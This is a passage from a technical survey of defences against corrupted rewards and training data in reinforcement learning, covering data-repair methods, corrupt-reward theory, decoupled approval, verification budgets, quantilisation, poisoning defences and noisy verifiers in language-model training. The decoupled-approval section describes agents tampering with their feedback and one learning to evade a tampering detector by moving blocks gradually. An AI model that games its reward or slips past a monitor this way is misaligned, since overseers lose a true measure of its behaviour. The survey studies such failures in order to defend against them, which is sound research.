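| All four elements, random or adversarial | 16.0 | 7.1 | 20.3 | 24.5 |

TRACER's lead over RIQL is small when only one element is corrupt and about 21% when all four are, though its score in the latter case is still low, at 24.5. The larger lead fits the idea that modelling the links between elements helps most when no element is reliable.

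To check whether entropy detects corruption, the researchers drew batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records and compared the average entropy of each group. As training went on, the corrupted group had the higher average in a growing share of batches, though the rise was uneven. Weighting the loss by entropy also improved the final scores. TRACER never changes a record, so detection helped here without repair.

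However, averages over 32 records make a weak signal look strong. If the typical entropies of clean and corrupted records differed by 0.3 standard deviations, the corrupted group would have the higher average in 88% of batches, but a single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 58% of the time. TRACER has to weight individual records, so the batch test overstates how well it can tell corrupted records from clean ones.

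Clean data can also have high entropy, as when the robot skips its safety check and faces a wide range of outcomes. TRACER would give such records less weight in the loss from step 2, so it may underweight real disasters, as a trimmed mean does.

### Replacing suspect actions and rewards

A learner gains little information from a record with little weight, which is a serious loss when data are scarce. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, therefore try to restore the correct values.

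They build on the Decision Transformer, which treats a recorded episode as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. It predicts the next action from the previous steps and from the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end. Because it has no Q-function, a false next state can't pass a wrong value backwards through the data. Their Robust Decision Transformer, or RDT, also predicts rewards and adds three safeguards:

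1. *Embedding dropout* randomly blanks out parts of the network's internal description of each state, action and return, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them.
2. *Gaussian weighting* multiplies each action's or reward's share of the loss by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the difference between the prediction and the recorded value. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 leaves 78% of the weight, and an error of 2 leaves about 2%.
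3. *Iterative correction* flags a recorded value if (δ − μ)/σ > kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors and k is a threshold. RDT permanently replaces the flagged value with its own prediction. After changing a reward, it also recalculates the return-to-go.

Correction begins after 50 of the 100 training passes because the early predictions are poor. In the main tests, k was 5 or 6.

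The researchers corrupted 30% of the states, actions or rewards in small datasets covering simulated robots, kitchen tasks and a robotic hand. Random false rewards ranged from −30 to 30. The scores below are averages over 27 combinations of task and corrupted element.

| Method | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| UWMSG | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| RIQL | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Behaviour cloning | 31.1 | 25.5 |
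| Decision Transformer | 45.1 | 41.7 |
| RDT | 57.8 | 54.3 |

Much of the advantage comes from the sequence model, since the plain Decision Transformer beats every method in the table except RDT. When Xu and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time, each helped, but Gaussian weighting generally helped most, especially with false rewards. Reducing the influence of bad records therefore seems to have mattered more than rewriting them, although the complete method did best.

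The experiments also relied on knowing which kind of data was corrupted, which a real user might not know. RDT corrected actions only when the researchers had corrupted actions, and rewards only when they had corrupted rewards. It corrected nothing when they corrupted states, so correction does not explain why it averaged 53.6 under random state corruption, compared with 46.0 for the plain Decision Transformer.

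The ranking changes with more data. On the full datasets for three robots, RIQL averaged 57.8 with random action errors and 60.4 with random reward errors, slightly ahead of RDT's 54.0 and 59.0. Xu and colleagues suspect that RIQL needed longer training. Yang and colleagues trained it three times as long on the same robots, with the same corruption rate and scale, and the averages calculated from their figures are 72.7 and 70.5. Sequence models with repair look most useful when data are limited.

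### Restoring whole transitions

RDT does not correct states because they are much harder to predict. In the kitchen tasks, a state consists of 60 numbers, compared with 9 for an action. When Xu and colleagues extended the correction to states, performance fell.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) restores states with *diffusion models*, which are best known for generating images. Training adds random noise to examples in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. Subtracting its predictions step by step can turn a noisy example into a clean one. But if the training data already contain errors, the network can learn to reproduce them.

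ADG gets round this by first adding so much noise that clean and corrupted examples look nearly alike. At noise level k, a clean example keeps a share a_k of its original variance and gains random noise with variance 1 − a_k. If the example already contained an error of standard deviation s, the total noise variance is

1 − a_k + s² a_k

With s = 1 and a_k = 0.9, the corrupted example has ten times the noise variance of a clean one, 1 compared with 0.1. With a_k = 0.1 the figures are 1 and 0.9. A network that trains only at high noise levels can therefore learn from both kinds of example almost as if all were clean. Too much noise, however, also hides the details that the network needs to learn. The method works as follows:

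1. Train a detector on short windows of consecutive steps, using only noise levels above a chosen minimum.
2. Let the detector estimate the noise in the middle step of each window, rescale the estimates to between 0 and 1, and flag every step above a threshold.
3. Train a second diffusion model, the denoiser, on the unflagged steps.
4. Use the denoiser to restore the flagged steps, then train any offline learner on the repaired dataset.

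Liu and colleagues prove that adding enough noise makes the two distributions as similar as required. Their proof covers normally distributed errors of limited size, and they assume that a network can learn effectively from sufficiently similar distributions.

They corrupted 30% of the steps, either in the states alone or in the states, actions and rewards together. Each entry below gives the average score over 12 tasks before and after repair. CQL and IQL are standard offline methods without special protection.

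| Learner | States, random | All elements, random | States, adversarial | All elements, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

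Every average rises with ADG. Liu and colleagues say that a standard learner with ADG beats its robust counterpart without ADG in nearly all cases. An important exception occurs with random errors in all elements, where the Decision Transformer scores 41.0 with ADG and RDT scores 51.8 without it.

To separate repair from detection, the researchers also deleted exactly the corrupted records, as a perfect filter would, and compared the result with ADG's repaired data on three robots. Perfect deletion did not fully restore performance, particularly with small datasets. ADG was about as good as perfect deletion for CQL, IQL and RIQL, and much better for the two sequence models.

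Deletion loses so much data because one false state spoils every transition or window that contains it. If 30% of states are false at random, a transition has two true states only 0.7² = 49% of the time. For a sequence model that takes 20 steps at a time, only about one window in 1,250 would have no false states. ADG fills the gaps that deletion would leave, so it can do as well as a perfect filter even though its detector makes mistakes.

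### When a model repairs good data

All these methods use a model to judge the same records it learned from. If the model has learned an error, it will flag true records as suspect, and changing them will make the error look better supported.

For example, suppose an action's true reward is always 0, but a sensor reads 2 in 60% of tries. A model trained by least squares predicts 1.2. The true readings are 1.2 away from this prediction and the false ones only 0.8, so Gaussian weighting with β = 1 gives the true readings a weight of 0.24 and the false ones 0.53. The next prediction rises to about 1.54. If the sensor read 2 in only 30% of tries, the first prediction would be 0.6 and the next about 0.16, closer to the true reward.

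The experiments show that this danger is real but often manageable. When trained with the ordinary diffusion loss, ADG's detector recognised some corruption at first but soon began to fit the corrupted data. Training it only at high noise levels made it miss far fewer errors. Of the three minimum noise levels tested, the middle one worked best. Few of the actions that RDT flagged early in training were really wrong, but by the 50th pass, when correction starts, 80% to 90% were. At that precision, 10% to 20% of the replaced actions were originally correct. The average difference between the repaired actions and the true ones still fell almost to zero, so most of these unnecessary replacements probably did little harm.

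Lowering the detection threshold catches more bad data but also overwrites more good data. The best setting for RDT depended on the task. With corrupted actions, RDT did better with low thresholds on a walking robot and a kitchen task, but it did much better with k of at least 5 on a task in which a robotic hand moves a ball. For ADG, Liu and colleagues tried four thresholds on the walking robot. The repaired data were closest to the clean data at 0.20, with 0.10 almost as good. At 0.05 the denoiser had too few examples left to learn from, and at 0.50 it trained on too many corrupted ones. A user without a clean copy of the data could not measure this distance and would have to choose the threshold some other way.

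Averages can also hide losses on individual tasks. With random errors in all elements, ADG raised RDT's average score, but scores fell on six of the 12 tasks, mostly by less than the variation between training runs. The largest drop was under adversarial state corruption, where RDT's score on a hammering task fell from 116.6 to 93.4. The scores alone don't show whether ADG damaged good records or something else went wrong.

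These tests also favour repair in two ways. Most of the errors were independent from one record to the next, so neighbouring records usually indicated the correct values. Some attacks aimed to lower a value function, but none tried to evade the detector. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' attack on world models kept its changes close to the size of ordinary prediction errors, so a method that flags only large errors would probably miss them.

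Errors that consistently favour one action are harder still. In the example of two actions with faulty sensors, a model that has learned the observed averages predicts 0.58 for A and 0.65 for B. Every reported failure of B is 0.65 away from the prediction, while every reported success, true or false, is 0.35 away. If the learner replaces each value that is more than 0.5 away with its prediction, it overwrites all the failures and none of the false successes. The averages rise to about 0.82 for A and 0.88 for B, so the learner still prefers the worse action.

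## The case that reward data alone are not enough

A learner that sees only the observed success rates of actions A and B, 58% and 65%, can't tell that B's sensor is the less accurate one. B could have a true success rate of 50% and a sensor that reports 30% of its failures as successes, or a true rate of 65% and a perfect sensor. More data won't help, because both explanations predict the same records. Everitt and colleagues proved that no method of processing observed rewards protects the learner unless the designer can rule out some kinds of corruption. The remedies either use information from outside the reward channel or add assumptions that the reward data can't confirm.

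### Two worlds with the same observations

In the *corrupt-reward decision process* of Everitt and colleagues, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

In the robot's shower, C_s turns every value into 1. The agent has access to its current state but not to R or C. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret across all the worlds the designer considers possible, where a world is one combination of transitions, R and C.

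The *no-free-lunch theorem* applies when the designer rules nothing out, so every R and every C is possible. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof takes five steps:

1. Take any world, with true rewards R(s) and corruption functions C_s. Its mirror image has true rewards 1 − R(s), and its corruption functions subtract the true reward from 1 before applying C_s.
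2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both.
3. The true rewards of any state in the two worlds add up to 1. If the agent collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M be the most that any policy can collect in the original, and m the least. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m.
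5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, and choosing the world where this regret is largest completes the proof.

For example, suppose a robot can spend 100 steps standing in the shower or baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 per step for both. In one possible world, baking is truly worth 1 and showering 0. In another, the values are swapped. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

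### How a Bayesian agent can fail

A designer can rule out most mirror worlds by assuming that few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt and that the environment is easy. The agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state as long as it likes. Good rewards are also common, meaning that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on.

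Even here, a Bayesian agent can fail badly. This agent starts with a prior probability for every possible world, updates these probabilities after each observation, and maximises the expected true reward. It uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, so it would leave the shower if it concluded that the reading there was probably false.

Suppose there are ten states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. Once the agent has visited them all, it has nothing more to learn, because each state returns the same value every time. If it settles on the state that shows 1, it would have seen the same rewards in a world where that state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is truly worth 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and good rewards are just as common, but the agent loses 0.9 at every step. Settling on a different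 state doesn't help, since a similar world exists for each one. With n states that might be corrupt, the worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, the same as for an agent that maximises the observed reward.

The Bayesian agent may still do well on average if its prior is accurate. But the prior then supplies information that the reward data do not contain.

### Why inversion still works

Methods that invert a known noise channel are consistent with this result because they also rely on outside information, the channel's error rates, which rule out the mirror world. For a binary sensor with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the mirror world would require a sensor with ρ0 = 0.8 and ρ1 = 0.9. The signal factor J is 0.7 for the first sensor and −0.7 for the second. A learner that knows J is positive can therefore tell the two apart, and one that knows both error rates can also compute an unbiased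 corrected reward. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case from their results because a designer who knows exactly how observed rewards relate to true rewards can recover the true ones.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower breaks the robot's reward sensor, every reading about the shower comes from a broken sensor. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn about the rewards of other states. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

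Suppose corruption depends on where the robot is, not on which room it asks about, and at most one room is corrupt. The robot collects these reports:

| Robot's location | Reward for kitchen | Reward for hall | Reward for shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A majority vote in each column gives true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Without decoupling, the robot would see only each room's report about itself, and these reports are 1, 0 and 1. At most one of them could be false, so four sets of true rewards would remain possible.

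Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. At most q of those reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. The average regret per step then falls to zero. In their proof, the agent collects the reports by a random walk, which can be extremely slow. For a grid of 25 tiles with four possible moves, their formula gives an upper limit of about two quadrillion steps, though an agent that planned its route would need far fewer.

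This remedy requires an extra source of judgments. A supervisor could evaluate situations while the robot is back in a secure laboratory, or the robot could learn from stories, which can describe almost any state, wherever the robot is. Watching a person act is less reliable, because their actions mostly reveal the value of states close to the current one. The sources also must not share an error. If the supervisor wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful, the robot will receive the same wrong judgment in every room, and a majority vote will reproduce it.

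*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to neural networks. In this method, a supervisor takes long-term consequences into account when rating actions, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. The policy-gradient update then changes the probability of the rated action.

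Suppose a leads to a state where tampering adds an amount c to whatever rating arrives. The average update is

E[(rating of k + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[rating of k × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so tampering has no effect on average. The calculation works because c depends on a, and the agent drew k independently of a.

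Suppose that working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. When the decoupled learner presses the button, it receives 11 if it requested a rating for working and 10 if it requested one for pressing, so working still rates 1 point higher.

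Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks that agents can push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
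| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using approval, which removes the incentive to plan for a chance to tamper. Decoupling cuts the remaining tampering by more than half. The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. It worked well on agents that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

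The supervisor in these experiments was unrealistically good, because the ratings came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on true rewards. A human supervisor would have to foresee the consequences of each action, and training lasted about 100 million steps. The proof also assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally, so it does not cover an agent that persuades its supervisor to approve of pressing buttons.

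### Paying for true rewards

A learner may also be able to check some rewards directly, through an audit or a secure connection. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, worked out how many checks a bandit learner needs. In their model, the attacker sees every action and reward and can change each reward to any value between 0 and 1. Without checks, changes totaling only about log T over T rounds are enough to ruin any bandit learner whose regret normally grows as log T. On the order of log T checks are enough to restore the usual regret, even if the attacker falsifies every unchecked reward.

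The simplest method checks every reward until the learner is confident, with an error probability of 1/T, which action is best. After that, the learner always takes that action and ignores all further rewards, so the attacker has nothing left to influence. The expected number of checks is of order

Σ log T / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the best action and another one, and the sum covers all the other actions. For actions A and B, Δ is 0.1. Over a million rounds, the formula gives about 1,400 checks, apart from a constant factor. Over a trillion rounds it gives only twice as many. Rangi and colleagues also prove that no method can manage with a number of checks that grows more slowly than log T.

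The learner can't always afford as many checks as it needs, because small gaps require so many. With K actions, at most B checks and an unlimited attacker, every method has a regret of at least order

T √(K/B)

on some problem. This is because B checks cannot reliably distinguish actions whose true rewards differ by less than about √(K/B). With a million rounds and two actions, the expression is 100,000 for 200 checks and 10,000 for 20,000 checks, so a hundred times as many checks reduce it only tenfold. If each check costs as much as one unit of regret, the total cost on the hardest problems is at least of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds.

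Checks can also help when the attacker's corruption is limited. Against a weak adversary with corruption level C, Secure-BARBAR achieves a regret of roughly min(C, T/√B) over T rounds with B checks, leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of actions and the ordinary regret. It uses the checked rewards to set a plausible range for each action's mean and moves any estimate outside that range to the nearest edge. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this improves on the usual bound of C once C exceeds about 10,000. Rangi and colleagues left the extension to problems with many states for future work. All of these guarantees assume that checks are never wrong, which is hard to ensure when, for example, a second verifier checks a language model's answers.

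### Choosing at random among good options

When no better data are available, the agent can still avoid relying entirely on the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapted *quantilisation*, an idea Jessica Taylor published in 2016. In their version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. This helps if truly good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

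With |S| states, of which at most q are corrupt, the assumption that good rewards are common means that at least (1 − δ)|S| states qualify. In the worst case, q of them are worth nothing and the rest are worth exactly δ. The average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|))

A high threshold makes the honest states more valuable, but it also leaves fewer of them, which makes a corrupt state a more likely choice. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the regret per step is then at most

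1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

The bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt and 0.36 if 4% are. The Bayesian agent's regret can be close to 1 in the same kind of environment.

Ordinary random exploration does not give this protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so it picks the good state half the time.

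Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a small grid. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles, depending on the version, had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning went to the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less in every version. With four goal tiles, quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, close to the 0.72 that a random choice among the four goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give.

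With one goal tile, the averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 for thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. This is puzzling because the empty tiles had a reward of only 0.1, so all three thresholds should have left the same two tiles to choose from, with an average of 0.45.

The agent gives up some reward for this protection when nothing is corrupt, and it can still be unlucky. In the grid tests, the true reward varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. In the boat-racing game, circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so quantilisation would probably give up little reward. In most tasks, though, an agent can't earn rewards by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that chooses between whole policies, but it requires estimates for every possible policy, and they consider it impractical.

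### Assuming that true rewards change gradually

If similar states have similar true rewards, a false reward may stand out from its neighbours. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, ask the designer for a distance d(x, y) between any two states and assume that

| R(x) − R(y) | ≤ d(x, y)

Two states conflict when their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them allows. The learner removes the states with the most conflicts first and stops when no conflicts remain. For each removed state, it uses the lowest reward compatible with those of the remaining states.

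For example, five tiles in a row, each a distance of 1 from the next, might have observed rewards of 6, 7, 13, 9 and 10. The middle tile conflicts with the other four, which don't conflict with each other. After removing the middle tile, the learner can use the two adjacent tiles to work out that its true reward is at most 7 + 1 = 8 and at least 9 − 1 = 8, so it must be exactly 8. Trimming could not recover this value, because a faulty tile that always reads 13 has no outliers among its own readings.

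On two 5-by-5 grids with several corrupt tiles, an agent without protection collected a true reward of 48. Agents with the detector collected 64, the same as those trained on true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes.

The designer must know how quickly true rewards can change and express the distance d on the same scale. If d is too large, the method misses false rewards, and if d is too small, it flags true ones. The method is unsuitable for tasks where only the goal earns a reward, because that reward is itself a spike. It also requires every corrupt state to conflict with more states than any uncorrupted state does. A fault that affects a whole region, such as a sensor that gradually reads higher as the robot nears a heater, may produce no conflicts.

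### Working backwards from the attack

Knowing what an attacker wants can also narrow down the true rewards. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, set no limit on how many rewards are false or by how much. They assume instead that the attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy π† and changes the rewards no more than necessary. If R is the table of true rewards, the attacker chooses the poisoned table R̂ to

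minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to

score(π†) ≥ score(π) + ε for every other deterministic policy π

Here ‖R̂ − R‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two tables, a policy's score is its expected discounted reward under R̂ multiplied by 1 − γ, and ε is the margin by which the target must win. The learner sees R̂ and knows the transition probabilities. It can therefore work out the target, which is the best policy under R̂. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case score:

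maximise over π the minimum over R of score(π, R)

where R ranges over every table that this attacker would have turned into R̂.

The attacker makes no unnecessary changes, so if another policy scores exactly ε below the target, the attacker may have lowered its score by any amount. If a policy scores more than ε below the target, the attacker had no need to lower its score. As in the design of such attacks, only policies that differ from the target in a single state matter.

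Suppose actions A and B have true average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker wants B to win by 0.1. The cheapest way is to lower A by 0.1 and raise B by 0.1, so the learner sees 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If it knows that ε is 0.1, it can infer that the true values are 0.5 + α for A and 0.6 − α for B, where α is zero or more. If it takes A with probability p, its true score is

p(0.5 + α) + (1 − p)(0.6 − α) = 0.6 − 0.1p + α(2p − 1)

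When p is below 0.5, the score falls without limit as α grows. The worst-case score is highest at p = 0.5, where the score is 0.55 for every α. The learner then loses 0.05 compared with always taking A, half of what it would lose by following the poisoned rewards.

With more states, the learner solves a similar problem over how often it takes each action in each state, which standard software can do efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards. The learner can therefore calculate a guaranteed minimum score without knowing the true rewards. However, for some poisoned tables, there are possible true rewards under which the defence does worse than the target policy.

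In the journal version, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023) report results for a chain of four states. The best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42, and the defence's policy 0.03, which was also the defence's guaranteed minimum. The defence recovered about 60% of the difference between the target's score and the best policy's. It also scored higher than the attacker's target in two larger simulated tasks, provided the learner did not underestimate ε.

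If the learner doesn't know ε, it has to assume an upper limit on it. If the limit is too low, the learner misses the attack and adopts the target policy, but a limit that is too high can make it suspect uncorrupted data. For example, if the true averages were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, a learner that suspected an attack would choose at random and lose 0.05 per round. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack also weakens the defence, because rivals no longer trail the target by exactly ε. A wider tolerance catches more of the altered rivals but also includes some that the attack didn't alter.

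The learner must also know how the attacker measures the size of its changes to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues show that the problem remains easy to solve if the attacker minimises the sum of the changes instead of the Euclidean distance. If the attacker minimises the largest single change, the guarantee fails for some poisoned tables. A learner that does not know what the attacker minimises may have no guarantee.

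An attacker who knows about the defence can choose ε to get round it, though a larger margin requires larger changes to the rewards. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker poisons a new reward table and the learner picks one of D settings for its defence. The attacker then sees the learner's choice and can adapt. The standard bandit algorithm Exp3 limits the learner's regret, measured against the best fixed setting, to order √(T D ln D) over T rounds. With ten settings and 10,000 rounds, that is about 480, or 0.05 per round, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. No algorithm can improve on order √T when rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. But to learn which settings work, the learner must see its policy's true score after every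 round, which the poisoned rewards can't provide.

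## Correcting rewards and preference labels in language-model training

Developers of language models often have some of the outside information that reward data lack. They can estimate the error rates ρ0 and ρ1 by running a verifier on answers they know to be right or wrong, or by having a second verifier recheck some of its decisions. They can then use these rates to try to invert the noise channel. However, the usual training algorithm rescales rewards in a way that cancels a simple correction, and the corrections it does not cancel may help for reasons other than removing bias.

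### From marks to updates

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this kind of training, turns each mark R into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

advantage_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

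The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO also uses *clipping*, which limits how far one update can improve the objective by changing an answer's probability. A *KL penalty* usually discourages drift from a reference model.

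Rule-based verifiers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics these verifiers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, while at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

Published error rates do not always use the same denominator. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, checked the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to the 500 problems of MATH-500. The rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Gupta and Joshi's error rates for MATH-500 are these counts as shares of all 500 answers. But ρ1 is a share of the correct answers and ρ0 a share of the wrong ones, so the signal factors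 of 0.90 and 0.50 based on those rates are too high.

If half the answers were correct, the rule-based verifier's ρ1 would be 52/250 = 21%, and its J would be 0.79. The language model's ρ0 would be 67% and its ρ1 32%, giving a J of less than 0.01. No other split between correct and wrong answers raises that J above 0.04, so the language model's marks carried almost no information about whether these answers were correct.

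### Backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues' *backward correction* uses the same formula, (R − ρ0)/J, that Wang and colleagues used for games and control tasks. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14.

The *forward correction* leaves the reward alone and multiplies each answer's gradient by a weight, which is ρ1 for an accepted answer and ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one. With ρ1 = 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Averaged over the verifier's errors, they come to

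correct answer: (1 − ρ1) × ρ1 + ρ1 × (ρ1 − 1) = 0

wrong answer: ρ0 × ρ1 + (1 − ρ0) × (ρ1 − 1) = −J

On average, the forward correction's update directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers. Correct answers gain what the wrong ones lose, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update is J times the policy gradient for true rewards. Both corrections assume that the chance of a reward error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The forward correction needs only ρ1 and doesn't divide by J, a step that can make the backward correction unstable when J is small.

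To estimate ρ1 during training, Cai and colleagues recheck some of the rejected answers. Their main verifier is rule-based. At every update, each answer it rejects has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that Xu and others trained for this purpose. If TinyV overturns f rejections, the total number of false rejections is about f/0.1. On the assumption that all accepted answers are correct,

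estimated ρ1 = (f/0.1) / (f/0.1 + number accepted)

For example, suppose the rule-based verifier accepts 400 answers out of 1,024, and TinyV rechecks 62 of the 624 rejected ones and overturns 14. That implies about 140 false rejections, so ρ1 is about 140/540 = 26%. A running average then smooths the estimate across updates. The rechecks take little compute because TinyV sees only a small fraction of the answers, but its own mistakes distort the estimate. If all 624 rejections were correct and TinyV wrongly overturned 10% of those it rechecked, the estimate would be about 13% instead of zero.

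### Why normalisation cancels a correction

Neither correction has any effect if the developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO normalises them. Suppose a correction replaces each mark R by aR + b, with a positive. Subtracting the group mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a:

(aR_i + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

In the group with two accepted answers, the backward correction changes the mark to 1.29 for accepted answers and −0.14 for rejected ones. The group's marks then have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62, so the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58.

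When marks are only 0 or 1, any correction that treats all accepted answers to a question alike and all rejected ones alike has this linear form, because two points always lie on a straight line. Corrections for error rates that differ between questions also cancel, because GRPO normalises each question separately. A correction could survive the normalisation only if it distinguished between answers to the same question that received the same mark, for instance by their format.

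Cai and colleagues multiply the gradient by the corrected value and don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Their backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group. Their forward version subtracts nothing further, because subtracting the group mean would make the method compare uncorrected rewards again.

### What the forward correction changes

The two forward weights can be written as a single formula:

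forward weight = R − (1 − ρ1)

This is the uncorrected mark minus a constant baseline. Subtracting a constant does not change the average update, so the uncorrected mark already gives an average update of J times the true gradient. The theorem for the forward correction would therefore still hold if the developer replaced ρ1 with any number. Cai and colleagues concede in an appendix that the baseline does not affect the average gradient in the idealised setting.

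Under the theory's assumptions, the average update already points in the right direction, and the backward correction doesn't change that. The correction shifts the mark by a constant and makes the average update 1/J times as long.

A baseline can still reduce variance, but this one often increases it. If the verifier accepts 30% of answers and ρ1 is 0.2, the average squared weight, a rough measure of the noise in the update, is

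0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46

Without a baseline it would be 0.30, and with the acceptance rate of 0.3 as the baseline it would be 0.21. The forward baseline suits a model that already gets nearly everything right, because such a model's acceptance rate is close to 1 − ρ1.

Any gains must therefore come from differences between practical training and the theory. The uncorrected runs used ordinary GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The corrected runs dropped that division and also learned from groups in which the verifier rejected every answer. Ordinary GRPO ignores such groups, whereas the forward correction gives each answer in them a weight of ρ1 − 1.

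Answer length may play a part too. GRPO as Cai and colleagues implement it divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length, and the constant then no longer averages out. Leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the average update increases

E[R / length] − (1 − ρ1) × E[1 / length]

The second term favours longer answers, which might help with mathematics. Ordinary GRPO has a similar term with the group's acceptance rate in place of 1 − ρ1, so it usually favours longer answers less strongly. Clipping also treats positive and negative weights differently, so moving the baseline changes which updates clipping limits.

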